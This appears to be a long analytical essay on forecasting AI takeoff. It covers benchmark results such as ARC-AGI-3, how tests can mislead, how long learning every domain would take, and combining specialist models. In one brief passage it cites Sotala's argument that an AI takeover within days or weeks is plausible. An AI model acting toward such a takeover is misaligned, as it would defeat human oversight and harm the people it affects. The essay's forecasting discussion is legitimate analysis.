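| What was new in the test | No information | Description | Two examples |
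|---|---|---|---|
| Only the puzzle | 60.5% | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| The combination of rules | 65.4% | 98.5% | 95.4% |
| Rules that had never occurred together | 63.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% |
| A rule, though each pair of its parts had occurred together | 56.7% | 79.0% | 90.8% |
| A rule, with some of its parts never seen together | 52.1% | 34.6% | 65.0% |

In the last row, for example, a network might have trained on rules that link two rows, and on other rules about columns, but never on a rule that links two columns. A correct description of such a rule made the network do worse than no description. Gangloff and Hůla think this happened because a network that always received a description never had to work out the rules from the grid, so it had no other method to use when it misread the description. When they hid the description on half of the training puzzles, the score in the last row rose from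 34.6% to 58.8%, while scores on familiar rules fell by one or two points.

An examiner who tried only new combinations would have seen 98.5% and concluded that the network could learn new worlds from a description. So testers should report what was new. We can't infer from the study how GPT-6.2 Astra would do, because the study included no language models, only one type of tiny network trained only on these puzzles. It also measured each network after training, so there is no learning curve for a new world.

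### How a test can mislead

A system that has met the domain before can seem to learn it very quickly. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the predecessors of ARC-AGI-3, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other. The foundation gave such puzzles to Google's Gemini 3 with the colours written as numbers, without mentioning ARC or explaining which number stood for which colour. In its reasoning, the model still correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta, so it had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training.

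Keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't fully prevent this, because developers can generate millions of similar puzzles and train on those. The *ARC-AGI-3* report suggests that this happened with the earlier tests, intentionally or not. It could also explain some of the rise from 0.5% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but we can't tell how much from the scores alone. A system that has been exposed to the domain itself usually scores high before any practice and then improves little, like System A. Exposure to similar domains is harder to detect, because the system may start low and then improve fast. To check for it, the examiner can change the rules but keep the appearance, or switch to another kind of domain. If the fast learning disappears, it was probably specific to puzzles of that sort.

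The test set-up can also help the system. In a variant of one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built while studying three of the public games. In another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. The researchers' ideas happened to suit the first game, so a good part of the 97.1% score is due to those ideas.

It isn't always obvious what counts as help. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objects to GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% because the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move. With a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised old material, scores tripled, and the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific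 settings to keep comparisons fair.

OpenAI seems to have the better argument if the question is what the system can learn. A person playing these games remembers what she was thinking a moment ago, and nobody would call that assistance. A strategy that an engineer wrote after looking at the games would be assistance. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness that falls between the two. It has a model write each game's mechanics as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. This method is general, but people chose it. The team also raised the headline score by using a stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and keeping the better result. One way to check for hidden help is to test the unchanged harness in a domain its designers never had in mind and see whether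 it still improves performance.

A long list of domains may really be one domain with small variations. ARC-AGI-3's designers had a practical check for this. If two games each take a 1,000-line program to solve, but somebody can write a single program of 1,000 lines or fewer that solves both, the games are too alike. This check keeps the games distinct, but they all still have the same grid, a handful of keys and levels that end when the player wins. On a list that includes plumbing and contract law, they might all count as one domain. If each new "domain" takes a system much less practice than the last, that is a sign that the domains are variations of one.

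Scoring by the number of actions causes a different problem, because an AI that has learned a game can score lower than one that hasn't. Suppose one AI finishes all five levels of a game but takes four times as many actions as a person on each. It scores (1/4)², or 6.25%. Another AI finishes only the first two levels, but does so as efficiently as a person. It scores 20%, because those levels carry 3/15 of the weight.

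The formula comes from robot navigation. Lassiter and Bent explain in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) that a robot that reaches its goal scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route it took. ARC-AGI-3 squares this kind of ratio, which sharply lowers the score of an agent that explores first. If a person needs 20 actions and an AI spends 20 exploring and then 20 winning, the AI gets 25%. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) analyses this as a trade-off between speed and depth of understanding. A preview of ARC-AGI-3 in 2025 ranked agents by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), an agent could then take up to 96,000 steps in a single game. In official runs, the foundation now stops an agent at five times the human median number of actions. The older rule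 is closer to a test of what a system can eventually learn, while the newer one is closer to a test of how much practice it needs. To measure both, an examiner should report the share of levels completed next to the efficiency score, along with the hours and the cost.

Finally, human novices may know more, or less, than they appear to. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* compares a teenager, who learns to drive in under 100 hours, with Waymo's cars, which had logged millions of hours by 2025 and were still preparing to drive in snow. But a sixteen-year-old has already spent about 90,000 waking hours watching things move and moving around them herself. Counting only her driving lessons leaves out that earlier learning, like starting System A's clock at 70%. The comparison can also go wrong in the other direction, because an AI system may have read every real tax code before it is tested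 on the invented one, and no human novice has.

ARC-AGI-3 is designed to reduce this problem by relying only on ideas that nearly everyone has. But people still come to it with years of physical experience, and many have played video games for years. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), which recorded people thinking aloud as they played, calls for tests that challenge familiar assumptions. For example, one could build games in which objects vanish when they stop moving, or move closer when pushed. If people slow down a lot in those games and the AI doesn't, part of the human score on the ordinary games came from prior knowledge. Recording each volunteer's background would also help.

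### Whether sample efficiency is one ability

The examiner can test only a few domains, so she wants to know whether a system that needs little practice in those will also need little in the rest. A few good tests should be enough if sample efficiency is a single ability, but if it is several, a system could learn games quickly and bookkeeping slowly.

Legg and Hutter's formula and Chollet's measure each produce a single number, which is easiest to defend if it reflects a single underlying ability. The idea of a single ability has some support, since people who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others. *35 Thoughts* questions whether sample efficiency is one ability, calling it "a crude label for a complex tangle of capabilities". It asks whether learning to drive is the same skill as working out an ARC puzzle from two or three pairs of grids, or spotting the trick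 in a hard mathematical problem.

Like Javed, he suspected that examples in a model's working input only bring out something it learned in training. His evidence in August 2025 was that models did poorly on ARC puzzles, but they now do well. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry in the foundation's 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. The 2026 winner scored 91.25%, and GPT-6.2 has scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Poor ARC results therefore no longer support his suspicion, though one could still reply that these models had been trained on similar puzzles.

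His wider suspicion has held up better. ARC-AGI-2 supplies examples to learn from, while ARC-AGI-3 requires the player to learn by trial. If both drew on one ability, models should rank in much the same order on each. But GPT-5.6 beat Claude Sonnet 5.5 on ARC-AGI-2, 92.5% to 83.9%, and scored far lower on ARC-AGI-3, 7.8% to 72.4%. The harness accounts for some of this gap, but tripling GPT-5.6's 7.8% would still give only 23%. Deciding what to write down also seems to be a separate skill, since Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points when the harness makes the models rely on their own notes, but not when it lets them keep their reasoning.

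However, the newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are near the top of both tests, so whatever these companies did in 2026 improved both kinds of learning. This is consistent with a single ability, but also with several abilities that improved together, either because developers worked on all of them or because they all depend on reasoning, which improved.

General learning ability seems more likely to be several abilities than one, at least in AI, because exploring, taking in a text, generalising from examples and remembering what matters can fail separately. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a way to find out which of these failed. ARC Prize staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare it step by step with the model's reasoning. Test domains should therefore differ in *how* one learns them as well as in subject.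 A reasonable set would include something learned mainly from documents, something learned by experiment, something with slow feedback and something physical.

### Reach, speed and retention in late 2026

The evidence for wide reach is much stronger than it was at the start of the year. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, which means it finished every level of every game in the test set without being told the rules or goals. In March the *ARC-AGI-3* report argued that models could automate a domain only if they already had enough knowledge of it and received exact feedback on whether they were right. The later scores count against the first condition, because the games require so little prior knowledge. They don't affect the second, because a level that ends when the player wins gives exact feedback. We don't yet know whether these models can learn physical work, or domains where feedback is vague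 or late, such as psychotherapy or running a restaurant.

A system that succeeds on a sample of domains may also fail on others. The test set had 55 games at launch. Even if these had been 55 domains drawn at random from a list of 800, a perfect score would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with about 40 domains on the list that the system could not learn.

GPT-6 Astra's record against the median player is good evidence that the best models now need no more practice than people do, at least in short games. It doesn't show how long they take, because the score excludes time spent thinking. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, or about $340 a game, while most people need only a few minutes per game. There is much less evidence about domains that take people months to learn. The older models in *Continual Learning Exam* improved only slightly at professional tasks when they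 got feedback and a second attempt. To say whether a current system would learn a profession faster or slower than a person, a forecaster would still have to extrapolate a long way from twenty-minute games.

The evidence is weakest for retention. ARC-AGI-3 tests memory within a game because, as *VISTA* (2026) points out, the levels share mechanics and a player has to carry over what it has worked out. The difference between 70.3% and 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that much depends on what the software lets a model keep, even over a few levels. But ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a model could still play the first game after learning fifty others. In the database test, even the best system made poor use of its earlier experience. The models' weights were fixed in all of these tests, so the results show only how well notes and saved context work. A direct test would have a model learn fifty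 games in a row and then replay the first ten without warning, using only what it had chosen to save.

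## Estimating how long it would take to learn every domain

A system that could pass such tests in any domain on the forecaster's list would still have to learn all those domains. The time this takes is E − L, the gap between the first system that can learn any domain and the first that is expert in every one. Suppose the list has 1,000 domains and each takes two years to learn. One copy, learning them one after another, would need 2,000 years. A hundred copies learning ten domains each would need 20 years, and 1,000 copies would need two.

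More than 1,000 copies wouldn't help unless several could share the work of learning one domain. If they can't, then with n copies

time to learn everything ≥ the larger of the longest T(d) and (the sum of all T(d)) ÷ n

Computing power may limit n less than one would expect. Greenblatt, replying to Patel's post for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), estimated that a human lifetime takes perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations and expected AI training runs of 10^27 operations soon. One such run equals about 3,300 lifetimes. If a lifetime here means thirty years of learning, the 2,000 years of learning equal 67 lifetimes, or 2% of one run. This assumes that the system learns as much as a person does from the same amount of computation, but Greenblatt warned that AI might match human sample efficiency only by using much more.

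### Thinking and waiting

Now suppose that of the two years, 1.4 go on thinking and 0.6 on waiting for the world, for instance for a part to arrive or a customer to reply. A system that thinks ten times as fast needs

1.4 ÷ 10 + 0.6 = 0.74 years

and not the 0.2 years that one gets by dividing everything by ten. At a hundred times the speed it needs 0.61 years, and no amount of speed brings it below 0.6.

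Extra copies can shorten some kinds of waiting. Suppose the 0.6 years consist of twelve trials of about 18 days each. Twelve copies can run the trials at once and finish in about 18 days if the trials are independent, but extra copies don't help if each trial depends on the result of the one before. Thinking has a similar limit. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, points out that a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times as fast, while ten people searching at once would be only a bit faster than one.

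A single slow domain can determine how long the whole list takes. Suppose the list includes designing hip implants, and the standard is that the implants still work after ten years. Learning the whole list then takes at least ten years, even if each of the other 999 domains takes 0.74 years. The average rises from 0.74 years to just 0.75, so a forecaster who looked only at averages would miss the delay.

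Uncertainty also tends to push the end date back. If each of the 1,000 domains has a 99% chance of taking less than three years, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. For an even chance of finishing them all in that time, each would need a 99.93% chance. A better learning method would speed up many domains together, so they aren't really independent, and the true odds are probably much better. Still, someone who is confident about each domain separately should be much less confident about the whole list.

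### Combining what the copies learn

The two-year figure for 1,000 copies depends on developers being able to combine the 1,000 specialists into one system with all their skills. They could merge the specialists' weights, train one model to imitate all of them, or keep the specialists separate and send each job to the right one.

Merging is the cheapest. If the specialists all started as copies of one model, a developer can simply average their weights. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, tested 10,866 merged models, each combining up to nine specialists in mathematics, science and programming. They found that the average error follows

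error = floor + A ÷ (k + b)

where k is the number of specialists, b is a small constant, and the floor and A both tend to be lower for larger models. If b is close to zero, merging five specialists removes 80% of the part of the error that merging can remove, and merging nine removes 89%. However, the floor is the error that remains however many specialists one adds, and it may be well above what each specialist achieves in its own field. These methods also give every specialist an equal share of a fixed total, so with 1,000 specialists each would supply only a thousandth of the change. That might be fine for algebra and geometry, which have a lot in common, but it seems unlikely to produce a good plumber who is also a good lawyer.

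Distillation takes more work and usually keeps more of the skill. In the version developers now favour, the combined model writes its own answer to a problem, and the specialist for that domain rates each piece of the answer by how likely the specialist would have been to write it. Training then makes the combined model's answers more like the specialist's. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) combined six specialists in areas such as perception, business tasks and general reasoning, and measured how much of the specialists' average improvement over the original model the combined model kept.

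| Method | Share of the improvement kept |
|---|---|
| Averaging the weights | 24.1% |
| Best weight-merging method | 42.3% |
| Best earlier distillation method | 79.8% |
| Liang and colleagues' distillation method | 97.0% |

The method starts from the averaged weights, focuses on problems that a specialist can solve but the original model can't, and gives every specialist equal influence. It also uses a frozen copy of the averaged model as an extra teacher to preserve the student's existing abilities.

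The 97% is impressive, but the specialists scored only 3.6 points higher on average than the original model (73.7 against 70.1). Copies that had spent two years in different trades would presumably have changed far more, and Liang and colleagues found that existing methods did badly when specialists had changed a lot from the model they all started from.

Combining the specialists probably wouldn't take long, if it worked. The main stage used roughly 5,800 new problems per specialist, so at the same rate 1,000 specialists would need about 5.8 million. The specialists can judge the student's answers immediately, so nobody has to wait again for a crop to grow or a court case to end, as they did when training the specialists.

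The larger worry is that learning from one specialist can interfere with what the student learns from another. In *Beyond Teacher Assignment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) combined specialists in mathematics, programming and following instructions. With ordinary distillation, the student kept 14% to 32% of the mathematics specialist's gain when answers had to be short, and none of it when they could be longer. A student that learned from the mathematics specialist alone did much better. The feedback on following instructions varied so widely that, in one model, it supplied 94% of the initial push on the weights. When Li and colleagues scaled the feedback more equally, the student recovered most of the lost gain in mathematics.

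Interference can also mean that improving one ability weakens another. In a final stage, Liang and colleagues raised their student's general reasoning score from 76.8 to 78.9, but its business understanding score fell from 81.7 to 80.9. Avoiding separate specialists doesn't solve the problem either. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) explains that training on every domain together can pull the weights in competing directions, while training on one domain after another can make the result depend on the order.

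The combined model sometimes does better than the specialists. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports a student that beat the specialist for each of its four tasks, by an average of 14 points. But this student also learned from automatic checks of its own answers, so part of its improvement was new skill that didn't come from the specialists. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a combined model that was more accurate on average than either its mathematics or its programming specialist. A model can do this without matching both specialists in their own fields, because specialists can be weak outside them. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), for example, each of five specialists led in its own domain and trailed the others elsewhere.

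All of these experiments are small compared with the list of 1,000. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a project that used twelve specialist models and aimed only to match them. The twelve were too big to fit on the chips together, so the software loaded them one at a time. With 1,000 trades, the student might also be too small to hold everything.

Keeping the specialists separate avoids interference, because their weights never mix. But a dispatcher then has to identify which specialist a job needs, which may not be easy. Li and colleagues tried choosing the teacher automatically from the student's answer during training, and this worked no better overall than fixed labels. Many jobs also need several skills at once. A restaurant owner deciding whether to sue the supplier of a new freezer that failed might need to know about refrigeration, contract law and her own accounts.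 Separate specialists could work on the problem together, but they might miss a connection that a single model with all three skills would find. A forecaster who counts such a group as one system should therefore test it on jobs that cross domains.

### Equal reach and unequal time

A thousand specialists who worked together well enough could form what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence, a large group of smaller minds that far outperforms any existing system in many fields. He also describes a speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does but much faster, and a quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter.

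*Superintelligence 5* explains that Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence are good at different tasks, so they differ in what he calls direct reach. But he says their indirect reach is equal, because each could in time build the others and so eventually bring about anything the others can.

The argument seems right, but it can't be used to estimate the length of a takeoff, because "in time" has no limit. It resembles the claim that T(d) is finite. Bostrom even extends it to humanity, which has the same indirect reach if it will one day build a superintelligence. Suppose a speed superintelligence could build a quality superintelligence in three weeks and humanity would need 300 years. Their indirect reach would be equal, though humanity would take more than 5,000 times as long. Bostrom does believe that any superintelligence could build the other kinds faster than we could build the first,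 but that is a further claim, and how much faster depends on how much of the work consists of waiting.

His own example of a mind that runs at 10,000 times human speed illustrates this. Such a mind could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, but a thesis that depended on a three-year crop trial would still take three years, which would feel like 30,000 years to that mind.

### Reed's argument that AI must wait for deployment

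In *The Goodhart Singularity* (May 2026), the writer Tom Reed argues that this kind of waiting will take up most of the time. He is responding to the idea that once AI can do AI research, a data centre full of automated researchers will soon produce a system that is superhuman at everything. His argument goes as follows.

1. Nobody gets good at most things without practice.
2. For most kinds of work, AI companies don't have the data that their models would need for practice, and often the data don't exist.
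3. Better sample efficiency can't make up for data that don't exist.
4. Simulations can't supply the data, because nobody in the data centre can measure real success or know in advance what people will want.
5. So wide competence has to wait until companies deploy AI throughout the economy, or rebuild parts of the economy themselves.

The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Reed thinks an isolated AI would keep improving on its developers' tests while its real abilities lagged behind.

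As evidence that AI needs practice, he points to its uneven abilities. Models have outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lost at tic-tac-toe. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI, where one engineer spends about a week fixing a single weakness in a leading model. He suggests this work wouldn't be necessary if practice in one thing made models better at everything.

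Skills that transfer between related domains could reduce the total learning time. Suppose the 1,000 domains fall into 50 families of 20, and the first domain in each family takes two years to learn while the others take 0.2 years each. The total falls from 2,000 years of learning to 290, and 100 copies could finish in about four years instead of 20. But if 1,000 copies all start at once, transfer saves no time because none of them has learned anything useful to the others yet. Transfer also doesn't shorten the wait for physical results. Observing ten years of wear in a hip implant takes ten years, however much is known about knee implants.

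Transfer might also improve suddenly. A reader of Reed's essay brought up grokking, in which a neural network that has only been memorising its examples starts to generalise after long training. Enough practice in enough domains might produce a similar jump, though the reader admitted that nobody knows where the threshold is.

Progress since May 2026 counts somewhat against the first premise. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can master unfamiliar games with very little practice in each. A mid-2026 review of forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) also describes rapid progress elsewhere. AI had proved dozens of esoteric theorems, and its software abilities had exceeded the author's January forecast by early March. But games, proofs and programs all give quick, clear feedback, so this progress is compatible with the rest of Reed's argument. A model that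 became good at negotiation or running a company without having done either would be stronger evidence against him.

He says the data is missing because text mostly describes tasks instead of recording people doing them. The internet is full of advice on negotiating, but has few complete records of negotiations, with each offer, the reasoning behind it and the result. For most jobs, he says, training on text is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, because the text is the work itself. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," he writes, meaning that no public archive shows step by step how founders raise a round of investment, as GitHub does for programmers' code.

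This seems right about many jobs, but Reed treats two situations as one, and a forecaster should separate them. In the first, a hospital or a shipping firm has excellent records that it won't share. Reed expects such owners to gain bargaining power, and an AI company could obtain their records in months if it offered enough money. In the second, nobody has ever recorded the work, so somebody has to do it and record it, which takes as long as the work itself.

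He is right that no learner can learn from data that don't exist, but this limit applies only until the system is deployed and data start to accumulate. If a firm negotiates 100 large contracts a year, a system that needs 10,000 negotiations to become competent would take a century, while one that needs 50 would take six months. Although both have to wait for deployment, this difference in sample efficiency could determine whether takeoff is moderate or slow on Bostrom's scale.

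Reed anticipates this reply. He doubts that researchers shut in a data centre could invent such a fast learner, because they would have no varied set of real problems to test it on. This concern is fair for learning over months in a messy workplace, but less convincing for short tasks, where the ARC-AGI-3 results show that developers have already produced fast learners. AI companies also aren't shut in, since they can release each version, see where it fails and improve the next. The essay's readers also suggested that companies would start with industries where deployment is easy and expand from there.

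### Whether records and simulators can replace experience

Reed doubts simulation for two reasons. First, a simulator needs a way to score success, and scores can mislead. He notes that on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, the projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept. Second, he draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek to argue that customers reveal what they want only as millions of them choose what to buy, so no simulator can contain that information beforehand. Reed compares this to the board game Twilight Imperium, which takes him about twelve hours to play. He spends weeks planning for each game, but the other players make his plans useless within about five minutes.

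*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) reviews research on human expertise that supports a more optimistic case. Experts get good by building detailed mental pictures of how things in their field behave, through practice with feedback. A firefighter, for instance, can imagine how a rescue harness will pull on someone's body and see that one way of attaching it would be dangerous. Without feedback, people can practise for years and keep making the same mistakes.

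So far this supports Reed, but Sotala points out that feedback doesn't always require acting in the world. Chess players spend more time studying published games than playing. They cover up the grandmaster's next move, guess it, and then check. An AI could likewise predict what someone will say next in a recorded conversation and check its guess, and it could study a vast number of conversations in parallel. Sotala also cites research in which software judged people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends did. So some preferences can be predicted from old records, and Hayek's point is partly a matter of degree.

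Records are limited, though, because they show only the results of what people actually did. A recorded negotiation, for example, doesn't show how the supplier would have answered a different offer. A simulated supplier could answer it, but as Sotala says of simulated people generally, the simulation is only as good as the system's current understanding of people, and checking it takes outside data. Better simulators will therefore reduce the number of real trials needed, perhaps by a lot, but some will still be necessary.

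In some domains, practice may not improve performance at all. Sotala cites the psychologist James Shanteau, who listed weather forecasters, test pilots, accountants and chess masters among the professions that perform well, and court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts and stock brokers among those that don't. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon find out whether they were right, while an intelligence analyst may face a new kind of problem each time and never get that feedback.

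In a domain with poor feedback, T(d) can be among the shortest on the list or infinite, depending on the standard. If experienced stock brokers are barely better than beginners at picking shares, a system could match the median broker almost at once, but it might never learn to beat the market reliably. T(d) may also change over time. Forecasting the weather was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology, and an AI might find patterns in other fields that people have missed.

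Sotala finds no clear lower limit, apart from trivial physical ones, on how long AI would need to become superhuman, and concludes that a takeover within days or weeks remains plausible. But he was considering a system that could concentrate on whatever was quickest to learn, such as mathematics and software security. He accepts that learning physics would probably require new experiments. An AI might therefore become dangerous in weeks and still need many years to learn every domain on the list.

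### Learning from every copy at work

Patel agrees with Reed that AI will have to learn most jobs by doing them, but he expects this learning to be explosive. In his June 2025 post for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argues that the biggest weakness of current models is that they don't improve on the job as people do. He thinks leaving notes for the next session isn't enough. He compares it to teaching the saxophone by having a student try once, write down what went wrong, and hand the notes to another student who has never touched the instrument.

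Patel expects what he calls a broadly deployed intelligence explosion once AI can learn on the job. Copies of the AI would learn different jobs and pool what they learn, an idea he later put to Sutskever. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), the copies are specialised agents that bring their lessons back to a "hive mind" model, which learns from them by distillation.

Pooling experience is especially good for learning about rare events. If some emergency happens once in 500 years of work, one person will probably never see it, but 1,000 copies will together see it about twice a year. Pooling helps much less when results take years to appear. If 1,000 copies each fit a hip implant today, they will all have to wait ten years to see how well the implants last.

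Patel also expects diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth might learn nothing important that the others hadn't. But much of what workers know is specific to one workplace. He describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that, but each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and Patel thinks it wouldn't be worth building a training project for every such task. So even an AI that had learned biology would still have to learn some things in each new laboratory, as a new employee does.

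Patel differs most from Reed on how long deployment would take. He argues that companies would take on a human-like learner faster than they hire people, because it could read all of a firm's messages and files in minutes, and an employer who was happy with one copy could start another. That seems plausible for office work, but it is harder to believe for surgery or building power stations, where somebody has to grant permission or supply machines and one bad mistake might stop deployment for months.

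In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person, and in December he thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. The newsletter Interconnects is more optimistic, arguing that longer working inputs and better retrieval will make systems appear to learn continually. The weak retention results in the database test suggest that this hadn't happened with the models tested there, though newer ones may do better.

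By August 2026, Patel was predicting in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that companies would release their best models sooner, because they lose experience every month a model is used only internally. He notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February and released it in June. He acknowledges that pooling many separately updated copies may be technically harder than updating one customer's copy, but he expects researchers to solve that too. The distillation results with six and twelve specialists are encouraging, but the explosion he describes would require distillation to work repeatedly with hundreds or thousands, without the model losing what it learned the month before.

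### A checklist for the slowest required domain

If there are enough copies, only the slowest few domains affect the end date, so a forecaster doesn't need a good estimate for all 1,000. The slowest will often be the domains with the longest waits, not the ones people find hardest. Most people find quantum physics much harder than growing apples, but a theorist can check a calculation the same afternoon, while an apple grower may have to wait years for a tree to bear fruit.

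The questions below help find and quantify those domains. The answers on the right are invented figures for a commercial apple orchard.

| Question | Answer for the orchard |
|---|---|
| Does the forecast need this domain, and at what standard? | Yes, at the level of a median commercial grower |
| What shows whether an attempt worked, and how long does that take? | The first good crop, three years after planting |
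| How many attempts must follow one another? | Two, since the first crop affects what to plant next |
| Which attempts could existing records or a well-tested simulator replace? | The first, because growers have records of past plantings |
| Who controls the records, land, machines or permits, and how long would access take? | Growers and landowners, who would need six months to agree |
| How much thinking remains after transfer from related domains, and how fast is the system? | One year at human speed, or 0.1 years at ten times that |
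| How long would it take to add the skill to the whole system and retest the others? | 0.1 years |

If these steps can't overlap, the total is 0.5 + 0.1 + 3 + 0.1 = 3.7 years. Making the system ten times faster again would save about a month. Losing the growers' records would add three years, because the system would have to plant twice. The forecaster should therefore spend more effort checking those records than estimating the system's speed.

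An early sign of success, such as the health of the young trees, could shorten the wait. But the forecaster would need evidence that this sign predicts the crop. Otherwise, the system may learn to grow healthy trees that bear few apples.

An estimate is also more useful if it gives more than one date. If 990 of the 1,000 domains would take less than a year and the last ten would take four to ten years, then "nearly everything within a year" and "everything within ten years" are both true, and readers need to know which ten domains take longer. The delay could slow the whole takeoff if those ten include building chip factories, but it probably won't if they are all like apple growing.

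## Using the distinction in a takeoff forecast

Once the forecaster has chosen a list of domains, a standard and a learning budget, the forecast itself takes four steps.

1. Date L, when some system can first learn any domain on the list within the budget. The evidence comes from learning tests in varied domains, and from how fast the scores are rising.
2. Date E, when some system is first expert in every domain on the list. This depends on the slowest domain the forecast needs, how many copies can run, and how long it takes to combine what they learn.
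3. Date R, when some system can first replace the best human AI researchers. R can come before L or after it.
4. Work out what happens between these dates, since reaching one of them may bring the others forward. Then add the time from E to superintelligence.

The forecaster should give each date as a range and calculate the gap within each possible future, rather than subtract the median date for L from the median date for E. Suppose three futures are equally likely. In the first, L falls in 2027 and E in 2029. In the second, L falls in 2028 and E in 2036. In the third, L falls in 2035 and E in 2037. The median dates are 2028 for L and 2036 for E, which are eight years apart. But the gaps in the three futures are two, eight and two years, so the median gap is two years.

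### Why AI research is a special choice

Learning plumbing lets a system fix boilers, but learning AI research may let it improve the way it learns. It would then need less time to learn plumbing and every other skill. Chip design and power-station building also speed up learning, by supplying more computing power, but they take longer to have an effect.

The system that does this research doesn't have to be a general learner. Its developers might have trained it on AI research alone, and it might be very bad at learning contract law. If it then designed a successor that could learn anything, R would come before L and would be the reason L came when it did.

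Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI before founding a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, makes an argument of this kind in the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025). He considers continual learning and data efficiency the two most plausible weaknesses of current methods, but he isn't sure AI needs either to automate AI research. Developers could pool lessons from all their deployed agents, update the weights regularly and build new practice environments quickly. He expects that once research sped up, breakthroughs in the missing kinds of learning would soon follow. The argument is more convincing for AI research than for most jobs, because an experiment on a small model can give a score within hours.

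How far AI research can speed itself up is a separate question. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland explains that the project's model divides the work into coding and "research taste", which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. He thinks unlimited coding would make research perhaps 15 times faster, and then the company would run short of computing power for experiments. He expects the fastest progress to come from better taste, because it gets more out of each experiment.

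Improvements also get harder to find. Suppose the total amount of research ever done has to double for each tenfold improvement in AI software. If each improvement triples the rate at which AI does research, the next one will arrive sooner than the last. If each improvement raises that rate by only 50%, the next one will take longer.

The forecast depends heavily on whether each doubling of research speed takes more or less time than the last. Suppose AI doubles the speed of research in one year. If each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, the first ten doublings take a little over three years. If each takes 1.2 times as long, they take 26 years. The project's early 2025 model used a ratio of roughly 0.7, and 1.2 is the middle case in its December 2025 model when only research taste improves. The December model also includes growing supplies of chips, which make progress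 faster than the 1.2 ratio implies, and the doublings still get shorter in 38% of its simulations.

### A worked example

Take the earlier list of 1,000 domains, which 1,000 copies of a learner could cover in two years if it never improved itself.

Now suppose all the copies first spend a year on AI research, and as a result the system thinks ten times as fast. (It must already know some AI research, or be able to learn it faster than the other domains.) If learning consists entirely of thinking, the total is

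1 + 2 ÷ 10 = 1.2 years

But if 0.6 of the two years goes on waiting for the world, as before, the total is

1 + 1.4 ÷ 10 + 0.6 = 1.74 years

The year of research therefore saves almost ten months in the first case and only about three in the second. The table starts from 1.74 years and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Time to learn the whole list |
|---|---|
| None | 1.74 years |
| The research takes two years | 2.74 years |
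| The system ends up thinking only twice as fast | 2.3 years |
| The system ends up thinking 100 times as fast | 1.61 years |
| The research also halves the waiting, because the system needs fewer real trials | 1.44 years |
| An extra 100 copies do the research while the other 1,000 start learning | 1.37 years |
| Combining the copies' skills takes half a year | 2.24 years |
| There are only 100 copies | 8.4 years |
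| One domain involves ten years of waiting | About 11 years |

Without the research, the list takes two years, so the research saves time only if it takes less than about 15 months, or if the system ends up thinking at least 3.5 times as fast. The research saves far more time when there are fewer copies of the system. With 100 copies, the list would take 20 years without it.

Thinking 100 times as fast rather than ten times saves less than seven weeks, while halving the waiting saves nearly four months. So a forecaster should ask both how much AI research would speed up thinking and whether it would reduce the number of real trials. The figure in the last row would fall from about 11 years to about ten if the system started its slow trials on the first day, before turning to AI research.

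### AI 2027

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three claims that people often hold together. The first is that AI will soon automate most AI research. The second is that this will quickly produce systems far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The third is that such systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. To get from the first claim to the second, a forecaster has to explain how a system that is good at AI research becomes good at everything else.

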